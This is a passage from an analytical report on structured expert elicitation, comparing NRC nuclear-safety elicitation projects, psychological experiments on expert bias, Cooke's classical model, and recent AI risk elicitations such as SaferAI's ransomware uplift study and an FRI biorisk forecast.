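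- **Time.** The panel spent most of its time on whether a spurious operation would happen and much less on how long it would last. It produced only two distributions for duration, one for alternating current and one for direct current. The reviewers thought that these probably understated the uncertainty.
- **Curve fitting.** The integrators fitted a standard curve, the beta distribution, to the estimates so that existing risk software could use them. This may have hidden cases in which the experts had two competing pictures of what happens.

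The last problem could easily occur at a cross-field node. Suppose two experts put a probability near 0.1 and two others put it near 0.6. A smooth curve centred on 0.35 would give the most weight to values that none of them believes. The original estimates would show that the panel is split, and the next step should be to find out why.

### Operators who make mistakes

The second trial project concerned errors by the crews who run nuclear plants. Six resource experts, four proponents and a lead integrator considered 14 ways a crew can fail. For each, the proponents estimated the probability of failure under different combinations of conditions, such as a heavy workload or a poorly designed control panel.

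These were conditional probabilities, like most nodes in an AI risk model. The project asked how likely a condition was to cause a failure if it occurred, but several experts thought they were being asked how often the condition occurred. For example, if a confusing alarm occurs in 1% of emergencies and misleads the crew in half of those, the right answer is 0.5 and the mistaken one is 0.01. The lead integrator explained the question repeatedly in both workshops. One proponent still answered the wrong question, and the lead left that expert's judgment out of the result. The panel had four proponents, so this removed a quarter of the judgments.

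A reader who saw only the final distribution would not know that an expert had misread the question. A misreading can look just like an unusual opinion, and an integrator needs to hear the expert's reasoning to tell them apart. This is a good reason to have people explain their numbers in front of others, whatever their roles.

### Coolant leaks and very small probabilities

The third project studied an accident in which high-pressure water from a reactor leaks through valves into pipes not built for such pressure. The experts estimated how often the valves develop large internal leaks, how often two valves in series fail from the same cause, how often an open valve fails to close against the pressure, and where the pipes are likely to break.

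The project used a much shorter version of the procedure. Six experts served as both resource experts and proponents, and a facilitator, one technical integrator and a project manager ran the process. Individual video interviews replaced the first workshop, and one face-to-face meeting replaced the other two. The project had no formal reviewer, but an author of the NRC guidance took part throughout and filled that role.

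At the face-to-face meeting, the experts and the sponsor discovered that they had been interpreting "common cause failure" in several different ways, which had not come up in the training or interviews. The term is standard in nuclear risk analysis, so everyone had assumed that they agreed on it. To see why this matters, suppose that each of two valves has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large leak in a given year. If the leaks are independent, both valves will leak in the same year once in 100 million years. If 5% of leaks have a cause that affects both valves, this will happen about once in 200,000 years, or 500 times as often.

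The lead asked the experts to use the sponsor's interpretation, since the sponsor's model would use the answers. The request was sensible, but the lead made it after NRC observers had joined the discussion, and the experts felt pressure from the observers. The NRC suggests that a sponsor's specialist either hold comments until the end of the day or formally join the panel as a resource expert.

The late discovery seems more likely to have happened because the interviews were individual, so no expert could hear how the others were using the term, than because they were held by video call. Remote attendance did cause trouble at the group meeting, where one expert joined by conference call and a poor connection at times severely limited what that expert could contribute. Better technology has presumably made this less of a problem.

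The experts also had to estimate extremely small numbers. Large internal leaks occur about once in 100 million hours of valve operation, or less often. For a single valve, that is roughly once in 11,400 years. Most of the panel did not normally work with such figures, so the facilitator showed them a chart of Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes, which they found helpful. But their practice questions had involved much larger probabilities, and the project concluded that future training should use numbers as small as the ones experts will have to estimate.

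The operator error project had the same difficulty. Some of its experts said they had no idea what their very small numbers meant, and some gave no estimate when they expected a probability close to zero. After extra training, the experts explained their reasoning better and their estimates became more consistent, but it is unknown whether the estimates also became more accurate.

### When one question needs several kinds of expertise

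The coolant project is the closest of the three to a cross-field node, because its questions called for knowledge of valves, pipes and risk models. The team asked every expert to answer every question. Experts could skip any they felt unqualified to answer, but they rarely did. At the end, each expert rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5.

The team took this approach because they thought that a specialist in one area may know something useful about another, and that each expert is the best judge of what they know. The second reason is doubtful, since people who know little about a subject may not realise how much they don't know. The project team and its reviewer did not think the approach had worked very well, and the project report listed it as a possible source of bias.

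Risk estimates can differ widely between experts with different backgrounds. In an invented example, two pipe specialists put the chance of a break at 0.3, while four colleagues with other backgrounds put it at 0.05.

| Whose answers count | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| All six equally | 0.13 |
| All six, weighted by self-rating (5 for the specialists, 2 for the others) | 0.19 |
| The two specialists only | 0.30 |

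The combined probability more than doubles from the first row to the last, although the experts' answers are the same in every row. The NRC leaves for future work the question of whether and how integrators should weight experts differently.

The NRC also mentions having experts answer only the questions in their own area, which none of the projects tried. This could work for the pipe question, but it fails when a question belongs to two areas, because no specialist in either would be entitled to answer it.

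The NRC advises teams to look for experts with a balance of backgrounds who are all comfortable with every area involved. If there are not enough of them, the team should narrow the problem until there are. For AI, the same shortage of experts makes the first part of this advice hard to follow, and narrowing the problem means splitting the node, which risks producing mismatched pieces. The cable fire project had a better solution, because its resource experts could explain the electrical findings to the risk analysts over many months. In the coolant project, nobody had the separate job of teaching the others.

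### Floods

Floods are more like earthquakes than cables or valves are, because the analyst again needs a curve that shows how often water will exceed each level and has to choose among models. *Structured Hazard Assessment Committee Process for Flooding (SHAC-F)* (Prasad, Nadal-Caraballo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the SSHAC procedure to floods from heavy rain on the site, overflowing rivers and coastal storm surges. Kevin Coppersmith, a co-author, was on the original SSHAC committee.

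The flood procedure has three levels instead of four. Level 1 is a rapid assessment by a small group of analysts and reviewers. At Level 2, a larger group replaces, updates or refines an existing analysis. Level 3 is the largest and most detailed study. In the outline by Prasad and colleagues, it is the only level with resource experts, who supply evidence, and proponent experts, who argue for a model. Studies at every level have reviewers and must treat uncertainty comprehensively.

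### A workshop of two and a half hours

In *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024) tried the NRC guidance on a very small project before the guidance was published in final form. They wanted to know how analysts estimate the time plant operators need for a task and the time operators have before something goes wrong. Six unpaid experts, four from the NRC and two from industry, met online for one afternoon in July 2022.

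Each expert had about four minutes to answer each of three sets of questions without interruption. Short discussions followed, and at the end everyone could change their answers. A week later the organisers sent each expert a written record to correct. Two prominent specialists contributed by email instead, partly because of their schedules and partly because the organisers feared the others would defer to them.

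The workshop did not elicit any numbers. It had no training beyond a short introduction, no trial run and no independent reviewers, and it did not divide the experts into resource experts and proponents. The two industry experts were consultants to nuclear plant owners, and the NRC's rule on conflicts of interest might well have excluded them, although all six experts declared that they had no conflicts. Including the two was useful because they sometimes answered differently from the NRC staff, who use the same methods for other purposes.

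Coles and colleagues conclude that the structure helped to reduce bias with little extra effort. They did not run a second workshop without the structure, so they cannot know whether it did. The experts made only minor changes after hearing one another, which could mean that they were independent or that the discussion was too short to change their minds.

### What survived, and whether it helped

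The four completed projects kept different parts of the scheme:

| Project | Resource experts | Experts who gave judgments | Integrators | Independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable fires | 3, of whom 2 were also proponents | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Operator errors | 6 | 4 | 1 lead | 2 |
| Coolant leaks | None separate | 6 | 1, with a facilitator | None appointed |
| Operator timing | None separate | 6, plus 2 by email | None; the organisers compiled the answers | None |

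All four projects kept some discussion among the experts and someone to run it. As the projects got smaller, they dropped the separate resource experts and the reviewers. Cutting these roles may be a mistake when a question spans two fields, because resource experts can teach each side what the other knows, and a reviewer can notice that the two sides are using a word differently.

No one measured whether the roles made the estimates more accurate in any of these projects. As with seismic studies, the NRC relies on the process for assurance because the true answers are unknown. This is reasonable for the valves, since even an operator with 1,000 of them might wait 11 years for one large leak.

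The argument is less convincing for the cables, because laboratories can burn more of them. If the panel puts a circuit's probability of spurious operation near 0.3, then 100 new tests should produce about 30 spurious operations, and fewer than 20 or more than 40 would be strong evidence against the estimate. This check would be better evidence of accuracy than the reviewers' approval, although it would be imperfect because a cable tray in a plant may hold hundreds of wires and a typical test has about ten.

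The two cable fire elicitations do not provide a fair comparison either. The first used one mixed panel and the second used two panels in sequence, but the second also had far more test data. According to the NRC and EPRI, the earlier estimates drew on only 18 test configurations. The extra tests alone may explain any improvement in the later estimates.

Most of the favourable reports also come from people who helped to develop or run the process. Jing Xing, who co-wrote the NRC guidance, was a reviewer on the cable fire project and monitored the work of Coles and colleagues for the NRC. Such people are well placed to notice practical problems, and they reported many, but they are less able to judge whether a simpler method would have done just as well. That would require a comparison with experts who answered the same questions without the assigned roles.

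## Experiments on expert judgment that test the role scheme

Nobody seems to have given the same questions to two panels, one with SSHAC roles and one without. But researchers have tested several of the assumptions about people behind the roles. A SSHAC study assumes that someone can argue for a view and then judge it impartially, that warning experts about bias makes them less biased, and that challenge and discussion improve estimates. It also assumes that a team should weight models by the evidence for them, whereas a rival method weights experts by how well they answer test questions.

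### Arguing a side and then judging it

A member of a seismic team may act as a proponent for part of a workshop and then become impartial again. Debating competitions are a good test of whether people can do this, because the organisers assign sides at random. If the two sides then disagree about the facts, it is not because debaters picked the side they already believed.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions. Debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before speaking, they gave probabilities for factual statements that would help one side if true. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they believed.

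Before the debates, the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on the strength of the case. After an hour of debate, the debaters in the online competitions could list more arguments for the other side, but neither gap had clearly changed. On the second day of those competitions, the gap on the facts was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

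A SSHAC practitioner could fairly reply that nobody asked the debaters to evaluate anything, whereas a team member spends months with the evidence, in front of colleagues who know which model is theirs. Some members have even recommended against their own models. But there is also reason to expect a stronger effect in scientists, because a seismologist who has published a model chose that side and has usually defended it for much longer than 15 minutes.

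The effect in the debaters would not change a hazard estimate much. If each side moved by half the gap, each shifted by about 3.5 points. If a whole team raised its weight on the alarming model in the earlier two-branch tree by that amount, from 0.2 to 0.235, the mean hazard would rise by 11%. If only one member of a team of five shifted, and the team averaged its members' weights, the mean hazard would rise by about 2%.

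The online competitions also had adjudicators, who answered the same factual questions but had no side to argue. The chance of winning the prize was $1-(R-r)^2$, where *r* is the stated probability and *R* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The adjudicators' chance averaged 69%, against 65 to 66% for the debaters. This is some support for not letting advocates set the weights, though the adjudicators may also have known more. However, even the adjudicators were overconfident, since answering 50% to every question would have given them a 75% chance.

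In a 1995 mock-trial experiment, which Schwardmann and colleagues include in their review, people who learned their side before reading the case disagreed more about a fair settlement than people who learned it afterwards. A later replication found the same effect at about half the size. A team member who has to switch to the proponent role should therefore probably assess the evidence first, although it is too late for someone who built the model to do this.

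The debaters' beliefs about the facts also became less tied to their politics. Before the debates, debaters whose politics favoured the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that supported it. Afterwards the difference was only 1.4 points, possibly because many debaters had just argued against their own politics. If scientists respond the same way, a team could ask members to present the model they like least rather than their own.

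### Warning experts about bias

In its 2018 guidelines, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asserts that the most effective way to counter cognitive biases is to make experts aware of them and encourage experts to resist them. In its 2024 guidance on expert elicitation, however, the NRC writes that awareness seems to have little effect, citing studies by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues and its own staff's experience of several elicitations. It adds that experts are at least as prone to bias as less practised people. The later view has better support, because the NRC cites no particular studies for its 2018 claim and describes the treatment of bias in those guidelines as deliberately simplified.

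Overconfidence is probably the most serious of these biases for a hazard study. The NRC mentions research in which ranges that people were 90% sure of contained the right answer only 30 to 60% of the time. Suppose a team's 90% ranges contain the truth half the time, and its distribution is lognormal with the right median. If the team reports a spread (σ) of 0.5, the spread should be about 1.2, and the mean should be 2.1 times the median instead of 1.1 times. The team has understated the mean by almost half, a much larger error than the debaters' self-persuasion would cause.

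Geoscientists also tend to interpret data as the features they know best. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) describes an experiment in which 412 people, from master's students to specialists with more than 15 years' experience, interpreted an artificial seismic image. Only 21% identified the correct tectonic setting, and their answers were correlated with their specialisms. For example, a student of salt tectonics saw a body of salt, and a specialist in thrust faults saw only a thrust fault. The participants could give only one interpretation and had no background information on the area, so the task was harder than their normal work.

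In a smaller experiment, six experts marked the top of an oil or gas reservoir on real seismic data. They then received data from six more wells and information about the geology, and marked it again. Their markings changed little, and two experts made no changes.

Neither experiment tested whether a warning would have helped. Seven experts in a study of groundwater models for Yucca Mountain did receive training on overconfidence and two other biases. The organisers noticed no overconfidence but could not tell whether the other two biases had affected the answers. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show what the training achieved.

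A defender of the SSHAC procedure could accept all this, because the procedure uses more than warnings. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells team leads to probe the limits of each expert's range, ask for the technical reasons behind a preference, and draw out unstated assumptions. It also recommends asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before asking for a best estimate. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine that the true value turned out to be 10 or 15% beyond one of those limits. If the expert can explain how that might happen, the limit should move.

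Whitehead and Curtis similarly propose making experts stop partway through an interpretation to carry out a set task. This could work, since in a follow-up to the seismic image experiment, the interpreters who considered how their structures could have formed over geological time were more often right. But careful people may be more likely to do that anyway. The NRC also reports some support for practice with feedback, at least if the exercises are well designed. A SSHAC team would therefore lose little by giving fewer reminders about bias and using the time for exercises.

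### Discussion and independent estimates

Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel out. If *n* experts each make errors with variance *v*, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the error variance of their average is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With four experts and a correlation of 0.2, the error variance of the average is 0.4*v*. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.6, it becomes 0.7*v*. Discussion then improves the average only if it also cuts each expert's error variance by more than 43%. It could easily do that if someone has misread the question, as in the NRC's project on operator errors. It is less likely to do that if the experts already understand the question and one of them is just more persuasive.

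According to the NRC, a 1999 review by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler found that interacting groups and mathematical combinations of separate judgments performed about equally well, and that simple averages did quite well. The NRC writes that a team's judgment is often far better than an individual's. But an average of separate judgments also tends to beat a lone expert, so it is fairer to compare a team with the average. The NRC also warns that some biases can be stronger in teams, for instance because members assume they agree or push one another towards extremes.

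Two widely used protocols try to keep the benefits of both independence and discussion. One is IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which SaferAI has used for AI risk. Each expert first gives a private estimate. The experts then see one another's answers without names and discuss why they differ. Each gives a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organisers combine these second estimates with a formula.

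The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, also starts with private judgments but ends with a single distribution that the group agrees on. The facilitator asks each expert for a minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles, fits a curve to each set of answers, and shows the curves to the group. Because experts with different views may find it hard to agree on what they believe, the facilitator asks them what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence.

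This imaginary observer has the same task as a SSHAC integration team, but in SHELF the people who supplied the evidence and argued over it also have to work out the impartial view. A SHELF session is much cheaper than a SSHAC study, but the debating experiments give some reason to worry about having the same people do both jobs.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared three ways of combining one panel's judgments. The panel estimated quantities for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease and also answered questions whose answers the organisers knew. All three combinations scored better than the individual experts. SHELF scored best, ahead of a simple average and the classical model, which weights experts by their scores. This is encouraging evidence for discussion, but it comes from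 one panel. Under SHELF, the experts also considered each question both individually and as a group, so its advantage may have come partly from thinking about the question for longer.

SSHAC practitioners can argue that these experiments do not test the kind of discussion they use, and that months of shared evidence and questioning should reduce individual errors much more than an afternoon's conversation. This is plausible, but a SSHAC team could test it with little extra work by recording private estimates before and after each workshop. The NRC suggests that consensus panels might perform better if their members gave individual judgments first.

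### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked for many years at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a method that tests experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the study's questions and a set of calibration questions from their own field. The experts do not know the answers to the calibration questions, but the organisers know them or will soon find them out.

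Experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. This creates four bands, which should contain the true answers 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score, which Cooke now prefers to call statistical accuracy, is

$$P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the share of answers that should fall in band *i*, $s_i$ is the share that did, and $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

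An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the method also measures information. The information score for each question is $\sum p_i \ln(p_i/r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the fraction of a broad background range that lies in band *i*. Narrower ranges give a higher score. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score.

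Suppose two experts answer ten questions, with invented results:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.996 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.004 |

Expert B is more informative, but six of the ten answers fell outside B's 90% ranges. Even without a cutoff, A gets nearly all the weight. Gaps this large between experts are common. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 professional applications, in which the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. *Expert Elicitation Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically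 accurate.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same questions that set the weights, but that test favors the method. A fairer test is cross-validation, in which the analyst sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the result on the rest. With ten questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for the test, and the analyst averages over all of them. In this test, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. The probability of so many wins by chance is less than one in five million.

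The same researchers also tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. They repeatedly shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences between experts, the best and worst scores should have looked about the same after shuffling. They looked completely different, so some experts really are better than others.

Critics have several objections:

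- **Earlier tests were less favourable.** Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 of the older studies, and performance weights won in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng looked at up to 40 studies and found performance weights and equal weights about equally good.
- **Ten questions are too few.** Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke and colleagues themselves note that the score of a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two equally good experts could therefore score 0.1 and 0.8 by luck, and one would get eight times the other's weight if their ranges were equally informative.
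- **The gain is in narrower ranges.** In the 49 studies, performance weights had a slightly lower average calibration score on the test questions than equal weights, 0.43 against 0.54. They won because their distributions were more informative.

Cooke has good answers to the first two objections. The newer studies are better documented and more uniform than the older ones, and large differences between experts show up even with few questions. The last objection is more serious for nuclear safety. A combined score that rewards narrow ranges suits many purposes, but the mean hazard depends heavily on the upper tail. A regulator may prefer a wide range that is a little too cautious.

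The results for best estimates also suggest that the weights account for only a small part of the improvement. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a single number from a panel. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted distribution did, while combining the full distributions with equal weights gave errors only about 1.13 times as large. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the equal-weighted and performance-weighted distributions were both close to 200.

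### Weighting people or weighting models

The SSHAC procedure attaches weights to models, and the team must defend each weight with evidence about the model. A performance weight applies to everything an expert says and provides no evidence about any particular model. An expert with excellent calibration may still rely on one indefensible model. Someone who is bad at giving percentiles may have collected the most important data, and can serve in a SSHAC study as a resource expert, whose evidence counts regardless of their skill with probabilities.

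Finding suitable questions is also difficult. Questions for a seismologist would have to be about moderate earthquakes or existing recordings, and skill at those may not carry over to extreme shaking. For a cross-field node, it is also unclear which field the questions should come from. A security specialist would probably do badly on questions about machine learning, and that would reveal little about how well they judge a company's defences.

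These are good reasons not to rely on scores alone, but they do not show that integrators set better weights than scores would. Integrators are experts too, and most experts in Cooke's data were poorly calibrated. Written reasons do not solve this, since a team can argue well for a range that is much too narrow. Scores would also have helped at Livermore, where nobody had evidence about how reliable the outlying expert's ranges were.

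Scoring also has a political argument in its favor. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, explain that Cooke wanted "rational consensus" when parties with different interests have to adopt a common view of the uncertainty. If everyone accepts the scoring rule before seeing the results, a party who dislikes the answer cannot easily blame the choice of weights. A SSHAC team instead asks the parties to trust its judgment, with reviewers as a safeguard.

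The NRC has left this question for future work. It presents equal weights as the ideal for a balanced panel and asks for a clear rationale for unequal ones. A sponsor could still use more than one method. It could give calibration questions to candidates for the integration team, use the scores for selection and training, and have the team weight the models by the evidence. It could also score the team's combined distribution, which would test the integrators without giving any of them a personal weight.

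### From short tasks to panels that work for years

The classical model studies are the most applicable to a SSHAC panel because they involve professionals answering questions from their own fields. They are good evidence that experts differ in skill and that many give poorly calibrated ranges. They are weaker evidence of what those experts would do after a year of workshops.

Self-persuasion is harder to extrapolate. Schwardmann and colleagues found effects only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, which may reflect publication bias or the choice of unusually divisive topics. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts as the others, but just as much confidence in their side. The effect also varied between topics, and on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap on the facts was more than three times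 the average. One therefore cannot predict from a study of university debaters how biased a particular seismologist will be about a particular fault model.

The evidence on discussion applies least well to long projects, because a group that meets for an afternoon has no time to look up data, run a calculation or change its mind slowly. A long project allows all of these, but it also gives people time to become attached to a shared model and reluctant to embarrass colleagues. Short experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

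A SSHAC project could test, at little extra cost, whether its workshops make experts' estimates more accurate. Before the first workshop, the organisers could withhold some measurements from the teams, such as recordings from a few seismic stations. Team members would privately give ranges for these measurements at the start, after the workshop on models and at the end. A few similar experts who had only the database would answer the same questions. If the teams' ranges became more accurate and the comparison group's did not, the workshops would probably be the reason.

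## AI risk elicitations and the roles they have used

No published AI risk study appears to have run the full SSHAC procedure or had a panel of integrators set the numbers. Researchers have used simpler methods, often a version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A Delphi panel reads detailed briefing material and gives its estimates in rounds (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). These studies still need people to supply the evidence, argue about it, set the numbers and check the process, but they seldom make those jobs separate roles.

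### SaferAI's ransomware panel

SaferAI's December 2025 cyber study, the source of the attack model described earlier, is the most detailed example. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues cite nuclear practice as a precedent for using expert judgment, but they follow the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then revise them privately. The human panel worked on one of the study's nine scenarios, in which criminals who rank in the middle of a five-point scale of attacker skill break into small companies, steal and lock their files, and demand a ransom.

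The organisers first reviewed more than 20 benchmarks and chose two whose results would represent an AI system's ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the organisers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so language models ranked the tasks in four ways, the organisers merged the rankings, and a security expert checked part of the result.

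The organisers then picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and matched each node to one benchmark. They generally used BountyBench for steps that exploit flaws in working systems, and Cybench for steps that need cryptography or inventive use of tools. For each node, the experts gave five estimates, one for each task, assuming each time that the task was the hardest the attackers' AI system could solve.

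Suppose an expert puts a step's chance of success at 0.3 without AI, 0.35 with a system that can solve only the easiest task, and 0.6 with one that can solve the hardest. When a new AI system appears, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and use the matching value without going back to the expert, but the whole estimate then depends on that one fact about the system. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark covers social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. For such a step, an expert has to infer how persuasive a system is from how well it solves the benchmark tasks.

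SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each node and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Ten nodes and five tasks make 50 combinations, so each expert had to produce 200 numbers, with reasons. The experts then discussed their differences at an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, before reconsidering their numbers in a second round.

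To combine the answers, SaferAI fitted curves to each expert's estimates and ran a simulation. Each run picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal chances, and used that expert's curves for the whole model. A Level 4 seismic study combines its experts' logic trees in a similar way.

Keeping each expert's answers together matters because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step a 0.8 chance of success while another gives each 0.2. Their estimates for the whole attack are 0.33 and 0.0003, with a mean of 0.16. Averaging the two experts at each step first would give 0.5 per step and 0.03 for the whole attack. SaferAI's method avoids that mistake. It also shows when experts disagree, whereas the single curves in the cable fire project may have hidden disagreement.

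But in this example, one expert's estimate accounts for nearly all of the mean, as the outlier's did at Livermore. A Level 4 facilitator would have to justify giving that expert equal weight. SaferAI's facilitators ran the discussion but had no such responsibility for the result.

### How the nine experts answered

The experts disagreed more over harder tasks only when estimating quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack. Their probability estimates varied much less, and the spread stayed about the same from the easiest task to the hardest. Murray and colleagues point out that this difference may be partly an artefact, because a probability, unlike the number of attackers, cannot exceed 1.

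They also tested whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and how far the expert's best guesses were from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the mean, while others hardly did.

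A low correlation could be a sign of overconfidence, or it could mean that an expert knew something the others didn't and was right to be sure. Murray and colleagues note that the whole panel might be far from the truth. Calibration questions like those in Cooke's classical model would have been a better test because they have known answers.

Two experts gave answers that look like mistakes. One estimated a node at a third of its baseline value, which would mean that AI makes attackers much less effective. Murray and colleagues suggest that this expert may have ignored the baseline. The other gave the same estimate for all five benchmark tasks at one node, although a system that can solve harder tasks should help attackers at least as much as one that can solve only easier tasks.

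Both answers could also be reasonable. The first expert may have thought the baseline was wrong, and the second may have thought the benchmark was irrelevant to that step. In the NRC's project on operator errors, the lead integrator excluded an expert's answer after finding out that the expert had misread the question. SaferAI collected written reasons from its experts and could have followed them up, but no one on the project had the job of deciding whether an odd answer was an error or a minority view.

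SaferAI had some technical review. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the nine scenarios, and one specialist checked each baseline model and usually got the changes they asked for. But Murray and colleagues do not report having reviewers who followed the process and judged whether the panel had considered the full range of views.

### Language models in place of the panel

Nine people took weeks or months to cover one scenario, so SaferAI used language models for the other eight scenarios. It gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and asked each for estimates. The personas did not discuss their answers, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. One human expert checked all the estimates for implausible values.

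SaferAI also ran the personas on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. The personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, halving three quantities would cut the total to an eighth. The panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the personas.

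The five personas also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but they were all versions of one model and so were not independent. They sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. The human panel's total never fell as the tasks got harder, but the humans had seen all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give higher estimates for harder tasks.

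In the models, AI systems of late 2025 already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. That is sensible, because nobody knows whether the human panel or the personas were closer to the truth.

### Whether smaller questions give better answers

On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether splitting the estimate into narrow questions makes it more accurate than describing an AI system to experts and asking them directly for the yearly damage. Jakub Krys, a co-author of the cyber study, replied that the answer depends on how well experts handle narrow questions and how well a model combines their answers. Experts had told SaferAI that narrower questions were easier to reason about, but Krys was not sure whether that advantage is lost when the answers are combined.

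The reply also mentioned that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every node but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the nodes, and the organisers chose that model.

In the earlier ransomware example, if AI doubles the chance of success from 0.04 to 0.08 and criminals still make 1,000 attempts a year, successful attacks rise from 40 to 80. If the better odds also attract twice as many attempts, successful attacks rise to 160. A panel could agree completely on the chance of success and still miss half of these attacks, because SaferAI's model does not link the chance of success to the number of attempts.

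Krys worried that experts asked directly for only the total risk would each picture a different scenario, and nobody would be able to see where they differed. An explicit model shows those differences, as well as which steps contribute most to the risk and therefore where defences would help most.

Dividing an estimate into factors loses less accuracy when the errors in the factors are independent. Suppose there are ten factors, each with a typical error of about 35%, or 0.3 on a natural logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of 2.6. If the experts make the same error in every factor, for instance because they all overrate what a benchmark score means, it is a factor of 20. Experts who can estimate the total directly to within a factor of five would therefore do better to estimate the factors if their errors are independent, but not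 if they repeat the same error throughout.

SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them but has lacked the time and money. The comparison would be worth funding. In a Level 3 seismic study, the people who set the values also build the model, and they can change it after they see the hazard it implies. SaferAI's experts only supplied values for a model that the organisers had already built.

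### Forecasts of epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how to get accurate forecasts on important questions. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), it asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%. Participants then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in language models. The median rose to 1.5% under the assumption that a model could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

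These conditional questions are a good way to split a node that spans fields. The biologists could answer them without predicting what AI would be able to do, since someone else could measure that later. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the virology test, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached the level in question, which most participants had not expected until after 2030.

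In an invented example, an expert gives AI a 10% chance of reaching this level in time, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it does not. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17%, or about 0.3%. If the expert learns that AI has already reached the level, the estimate rises to 1.5%, even though the expert's beliefs about biology have not changed.

However, experts who learn that a model passed the test years early may also decide that the test was easier than they had assumed, or less relevant to building a weapon. In that case, 1.5% would no longer be their estimate. An integration team could have asked them about this, which isn't possible once a survey has closed.

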